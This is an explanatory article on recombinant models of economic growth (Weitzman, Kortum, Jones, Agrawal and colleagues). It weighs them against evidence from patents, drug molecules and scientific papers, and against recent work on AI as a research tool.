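which is the Romer/Jones knowledge production function. Agrawal and colleagues suggest a reason why search might work like this. Suppose an inventor starts from a combination that already works and varies one ingredient at a time. The number of variations then grows only in proportion to the number of ideas within reach. They do not derive φ any more than Romer or Jones did, but they do give it a meaning, namely how much of existing knowledge a researcher can get at.

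A θ even slightly above 0 changes the outcome completely. With φ at one half and δ at 1, one researcher makes this many discoveries a year:

| Stock of ideas | Ideas within reach | Discoveries, θ = 0 | Discoveries, θ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 69 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 693 | 102,300 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 6,931 | about 10^32 |

With a fixed number of researchers and θ at 0.01, the growth rate of knowledge falls until the stock reaches about 53,000 ideas, then rises without limit, so the stock becomes infinite in a finite time. Cutting θ to 0.001 only moves the turning point to about 5.3 million ideas.

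Agrawal and colleagues avoid the explosion by assuming that θ falls towards 0 as knowledge accumulates, because eventually no search method can cope with the growing complexity. They admit that the assumption is appealing partly because unbounded growth would wreck the model. The assumption also has to be stronger than they state. If θ falls as A^(−1/4), for instance, it approaches 0 but is still 0.01 at 100 million ideas, and the table shows the effect of a θ that size. When φ is one half, growth doesn't explode if θ falls as fast as the number of ideas within reach rises.

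They built the model to study AI, which enters it in two ways. Tools that help researchers find relevant knowledge raise φ, which raises the long-run growth rate. With λ at 1 and a population growing by 1% a year, a rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises growth from 2% to 2.5%. Tools that predict which combinations will work raise θ. They speed up discovery for a time, but leave the long-run rate unchanged if complexity eventually outweighs this gain. Clancy finds that assumption convincing. Treating each of the patent office's 150,000 subclasses as one idea gives around 10^45,000 combinations, too many for any machine to check one by one. As with Jones's screening, though, the difficulty depends on how many of them a good method can skip.

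The gain from teamwork also depends on θ. If θ is 0.01, two researchers who each have 100 ideas, with none in common, make a total of 200 discoveries working separately. They make 300 if they pool their ideas, because ideas from one can then combine with ideas from the other. If θ is 0, they make no more discoveries by pooling their ideas than by working separately.

### Where each model puts the limit

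The models differ most clearly in what holds growth back, and in what happens when the number of workers stays constant:

| Model | Binding limit | Growth with a constant workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Weitzman | Money for testing combinations | Steady |
| Tsur and Zemel | The same, plus people's willingness to invest | Steady or none |
| Kortum | The number of draws researchers can make | Fades |
| Jones | The rate at which researchers can take in new ingredients | Fades |
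| Agrawal and colleagues | Researchers' access to knowledge and ability to search it | Fades, or explodes if θ stays above 0 |

The differences in the last column depend largely on what each model treats as the input to research. In Weitzman's model, research uses output, which grows along with knowledge. In the models of Kortum, Jones and Agrawal's group, research uses people's time, and better technology does not increase the number of people. Without population growth, these three models need research to become easier in order to sustain growth, and only Agrawal's group describes how that could happen, through better search.

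## Evidence from patents, drugs and AI-assisted research

Most of these models assume that people invent by combining existing ideas. Weitzman adds that the scarce resource is the capacity to test and develop the combinations. Economists can check both claims, at least roughly, because patents, drug molecules and scientific papers record what inventors combined, and research budgets show how much they spent.

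### How much of invention is recombination

The United States patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make the invention new. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues used these codes to study every patent from 1790 to 2010 in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), and found that 77% carry at least two. In the nineteenth century nearly half of all patents had a single code, but now only about 12% do. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, while new combinations of codes kept pace with the number of patents. About 60% of patents contain a combination that nobody had patented before, and the rest reuse an old one.

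Jones cites a study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, which found that the share of patents combining known technologies in a new way rose from half in the nineteenth century to over three-quarters recently. Youn's group found a constant share. Both teams used patent classifications, so they probably differ in what they count as a new combination.

Some of the apparent dominance of recombination may also come from the way patents are coded. An examiner chooses from about 161,000 existing codes to describe each invention, and creates a new one only if none of them fits.

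Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, avoids this problem by looking at the inventions themselves. A typical small-molecule drug consists of a carbon backbone with several functional groups attached. These groups are clusters of atoms that largely determine how the drug behaves in the body. Acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, has two functional groups on a ring of carbon atoms. Teng used an algorithm to identify the functional groups in 13,786 anti-allergic drugs that 310 firms patented between 1990 and 2010. Most were only candidates, since firms usually patent a molecule before testing it on people.

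A drug counts as novel if it contains a group that no earlier drug in the data had. It counts as a recombination if all its groups are known but the firm had never combined them. Of the drugs, 79% were recombinations, 13% were novel, and the rest reused a combination the firm already had. If a combination must be new to the whole market rather than just to the firm, the share of recombinations falls to 65%. The novel share fell from 20% in 1990 to 8% in 2010.

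These figures count all drugs equally, but novel drugs tend to be worth more. Teng estimates from stock-market reactions that, among drugs that reached clinical trials, novel ones were worth 63% more on average than those that recombined groups the firm had already used.

To find out how much growth depends on recombination, Teng built a model of competing drug firms, fitted it to these data and then made recombination impossible in the model. Growth fell by about 80% at once and eventually to zero. The initial fall follows almost directly from the data, because about 80% of new products in the model were recombinations before the change. The eventual fall to zero depends on the assumption that new ingredients keep getting harder to find, without limit. The data support this assumption over 20 years, but the model extends the trend indefinitely.

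Teng's data also suggest that combinations are not scarce. A typical drug has about five functional groups, and the 1,044 groups in the sample allow about 10 trillion different sets of five. Chemistry rules out many of these sets, but firms patented only about 650 drugs a year, and this number stayed roughly level as the stock of known groups grew. A firm that knows twice as many groups as another of the same size patents about 1.8 times as many drugs over the next five years. But it has about four times as many pairs to choose from and 32 times as many sets of five, so something other than the supply of combinations must be limiting how many drugs it patents.

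*Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) offers less favorable evidence on recombination. It scores 41 million papers on atypicality and disruption. Atypicality measures the distance between the pieces of earlier knowledge that a paper combines. Disruption measures whether later researchers cite the paper instead of the work it built on. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA is in the top 1% for disruption, and the 2001 draft of the human genome is in the bottom 13%.

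More atypical papers were less disruptive in every field and period and for teams of every size. Disruptive papers tended to be on the same topic as the work they displaced. For example, the most-cited reference in Watson and Crick's paper on DNA was a rival three-stranded model, which their paper made obsolete. Atypical papers more often applied a dominant idea to a distant field.

Li and colleagues present this as evidence against recombinant growth theory. It is weak evidence against Weitzman's model, in which the distance between ideas plays no part and a useful idea need not overturn anything. The human genome, for example, was extremely useful regardless of its disruption score. The finding matters more for Jones's model, where a combination raises productivity only if it beats the best one so far. If distant combinations seldom do that, a larger supply of them is worth less than you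 would expect from their number.

### What a useful idea costs

Weitzman's steady growth requires the cost of a useful idea to stay constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth for ever. Bloom, van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this kind of prediction by dividing growth by the number of researchers, and found that the result, which they call research productivity, has fallen sharply almost everywhere. Asterisk sets out their main cases:

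| Case | Growth | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Density of computer chips, 1971–2014 | Steady at 35% a year | 18-fold |
| Yields of major US crops, 1969–2009 | Steady at 1.5% a year | 6-fold to 24-fold |
| US economy since the 1930s | Slower than before | 20-fold |

If growth is a fair measure of useful ideas, the last row implies that a useful idea now takes at least 20 times as much research effort as in the 1930s. In the earlier Cobb-Douglas example, a tenfold rise was enough to cut growth from 2.0% to 0.43%. On this reading, the United States has avoided a similar fall only by putting far more people into research.

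But growth may be a poor measure of ideas. If researchers bred better seeds every year but farmers hesitated to buy them, yields would stagnate even though the research was productive. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues therefore measured separately how many patents firms get from their research and how much growth goes with those patents. They linked patents to census records of all American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

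Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research have risen since 1977. They fell only among companies listed on the stock market, whose data earlier researchers had often used. When a firm raised its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by 2.6% in the late 1970s and by 4.8% in the mid-2010s. Both figures are well below the 10% that Weitzman's equation would suggest, though the equation describes a whole economy rather than one firm.

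The extra patents don't seem to be trivial. According to Asterisk, the number of breakthrough patents per research dollar has tripled. Their text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Fort and colleagues also found that the link between a firm's growth in patents and its growth in productivity has not weakened, but that the productivity growth not accounted for by a firm's own patents has declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be gaining less from each other's ideas, while Asterisk points to markets in which the most productive firms take customers from other firms less readily than they used to.

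If Bloom's group is right, Weitzman's research equation fails because the cost of a useful idea is rising. If Fort's group is right, that equation holds fairly well, but the output equation fails because it assumes that new knowledge always raises output in the same proportion. Either failure would end steady growth if the workforce stayed constant. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas and that the unpatented ones may have become harder to find.

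Jones's model partly reconciles these findings. In its simplest version, each researcher finds as many improvements as ever, but each improvement is a smaller percentage of what already exists, so growth per researcher falls. But researchers' wages rise with productivity, so in this version patents per dollar should have fallen, whereas Fort's group found that they rose.

### Counting new ideas

Jones proposed a way to test his model against Kortum's. In Kortum's model, the average percentage size of improvements stays the same, so steady growth needs a constant number of them each year, whereas in Jones's the average size shrinks, so steady growth needs a rising number. When Kortum was writing, patent counts suggested a constant number, since American inventors had received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019 they received 186,000 of the 390,000 patents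 that the US patent office granted. Jones calculates that if every patent were an improvement of the kind Kortum describes, American growth should have become about eight times as fast.

Legal reforms since 1980 may have changed what counts as a patent, so Jones checked other measures. Between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge in patenting, patents rose in 121 of 129 technology classes. Breakthrough patents increased more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. They collapsed during the Second World War, were fairly stable from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002. Computers and electronics account for much of the rise, but breakthrough patents in other fields still grew by 2.0% a year from 1950. The number of academic publications has grown by 3% to 4% a year since 1970. None of these series looks constant, which is hard to reconcile with Kortum's model.

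The test doesn't distinguish Jones's model from Weitzman's, though. On Weitzman's balanced path, the stock of useful ideas grows at a constant percentage rate, so the number of new ones each year grows at that rate too. At 2% growth, the number added each year doubles about every 35 years.

Patents per person would better distinguish the two models. They should rise steadily in Weitzman's model, because each researcher has a growing budget, and stay level in the simplest version of Jones's. Jones notes that they were roughly level from 1930 to 1990 and have risen since. If patents are a fair measure of useful ideas, the first 60 years are evidence against Weitzman's model. The period since 1990 fits his model better, but it also fits a version of Jones's in which existing knowledge makes researchers more productive. The legal reforms also affect this period most.

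### Choosing among 10^80 mixtures

If Bloom's group is right that each researcher achieves less than before, the natural remedy is more researchers, and AI could supply them. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that the case for this remedy is weaker if the main constraint on growth is something other than a shortage of researchers. But AI could also improve the choice of what to test, an effect that Weitzman's model largely leaves out.

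Romer's chemistry set shows why it matters which combinations researchers choose to test. Each added ingredient doubles the number of possible mixtures, so 266 ingredients allow about 10^80 mixtures. A machine testing a billion billion mixtures every second since the universe began would have tested fewer than 10^36, so faster computers will never make an exhaustive search possible.

However, nobody has to test every mixture if similar mixtures behave in similar ways. Suppose each ingredient adds or subtracts a fixed amount of value, whatever else is in the mixture. Then 267 tests are enough to find the best of the 10^80 mixtures. One tests a starting mixture, and the other 266 each change one ingredient to measure its effect. If pairs of ingredients also affect each other, about 35,500 accurate tests are enough to measure all the effects, and finding the best mixture then requires only computation.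 But if the value of each mixture is unrelated to that of every other, as Jones's theorem assumes, past tests reveal nothing about untested mixtures, and no method does better than picking at random.

Real inventions seem to lie somewhere between these extremes. Chemists often keep the core of a molecule and swap the groups attached to it. Teng notes that they have used statistical models since the 1960s to predict which swaps will work. The patents that reuse old combinations are also evidence of selection. Youn and colleagues calculate that inventors who chose combinations at random would hardly ever have repeated one.

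*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, working paper 2023, published as an article in 2024) models this kind of selection. An innovator faces 2^N possible designs, and a predictive model gives each one a probability of success. The innovator tests the design most likely to succeed first and works down the list, stopping at the first success or when the next design's chance is too low to justify the cost of a test. If a test costs 1% of the prize, any design with less than a 1% chance is not worth testing.

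Suppose 10 out of 1,000 candidate molecules work. A chemist who tests them in random order needs 91 tests on average to find one that works. If a predictive model puts all 10 in its top 100, and the chemist tests those in random order, the average falls to about 9. In Weitzman's terms, the success bought by each dollar, π′(0), has risen tenfold. If that happened in all research, growth in the Cobb-Douglas example would rise from 2.0% to 9.3% a year.

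Nine months of testing would still remain, so producing the ranking in a second instead of a week would barely shorten the search. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that much of the potential gain from AI may be lost unless laboratories also invest heavily in testing capacity. Weitzman's argument is similar, except that combinations become plentiful rather than predictions.

The kind of testing capacity matters too. Testing all of the top 100 molecules at once gives a laboratory its answer in a month, but it has to pay for 100 tests. Testing them in turn gives an answer after about nine tests, but takes nine months. If each test took a day instead of a month, testing in turn would take only nine days and would usually be better. Agrawal's group therefore expects research to settle into either slow tests run side by side or fast tests run one after another, and sees large potential benefits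 in policies that move research towards fast tests. Their example is the "self-driving" laboratory, in which an AI system proposes an experiment, a robot carries it out and the system learns from the result.

In 2023 they described the AI then in use as a set of narrow tools for searching fixed spaces, such as possible molecules. They thought a model like their earlier one, in which AI combines ideas freely, might suit systems closer to human intelligence. By 2026 economists were modelling AI as a research assistant that works across fields.

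### How far apart the ideas are

In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) ask whether an AI research assistant leads firms to combine ideas that are further apart. In their model, a combination of distant ideas is less likely to succeed than a combination of similar ones, but adds more to knowledge if it does. A successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovation replaces it. AI performs a given share of research tasks and makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones.

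In their October 2026 version, automation at first makes firms more adventurous, but past a certain point it can make them less so because of competition. A firm that connects two distant fields also opens up possibilities for its rivals, which hastens its own replacement. This matters more when innovation is already fast.

Suppose the firm discounts future profits at 5% a year, the rate in the paper's simulations. A monopoly is then worth 10 years of profit if rivals replace it after 20 years on average, but only 4 if they replace it after 5. If choosing a more distant combination made rivals 20% faster, the 20-year monopoly would lose 9% of its value and the 5-year one 14%. By speeding up everyone's research, AI therefore increases the share of a monopoly's value that a firm loses by choosing a more distant combination.

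In the baseline simulation, the distance between combined ideas peaks when AI performs about 80% of research tasks, but knowledge growth keeps rising beyond that point because innovations come more often. With a second set of assumptions, distance peaks at about 25%, and growth starts to fall beyond about 70%. Bazzichi and colleagues chose these parameters for illustration, so the simulations are of little use for predicting the actual turning point. There may be no turning point, because automation never shortens the distance if distant combinations open up no more opportunities for rivals than close ones do.

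The model gives firmer support to the view that firms are too cautious. They combine ideas that are too close together for society's good whenever a typical innovation raises the stock of knowledge by less than about 172%, as almost any real innovation would. Firms consider the profits they lose to later innovators, but not what everyone else gains from those later innovations. This result compares long-run paths with the number of research firms held fixed, so it ignores how changing the distance between combined ideas might affect that number.

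Early evidence on AI and the direction of research is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite Hao and co-authors' study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. In that study, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite Hill and Stein's study of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on proteins with known structures.
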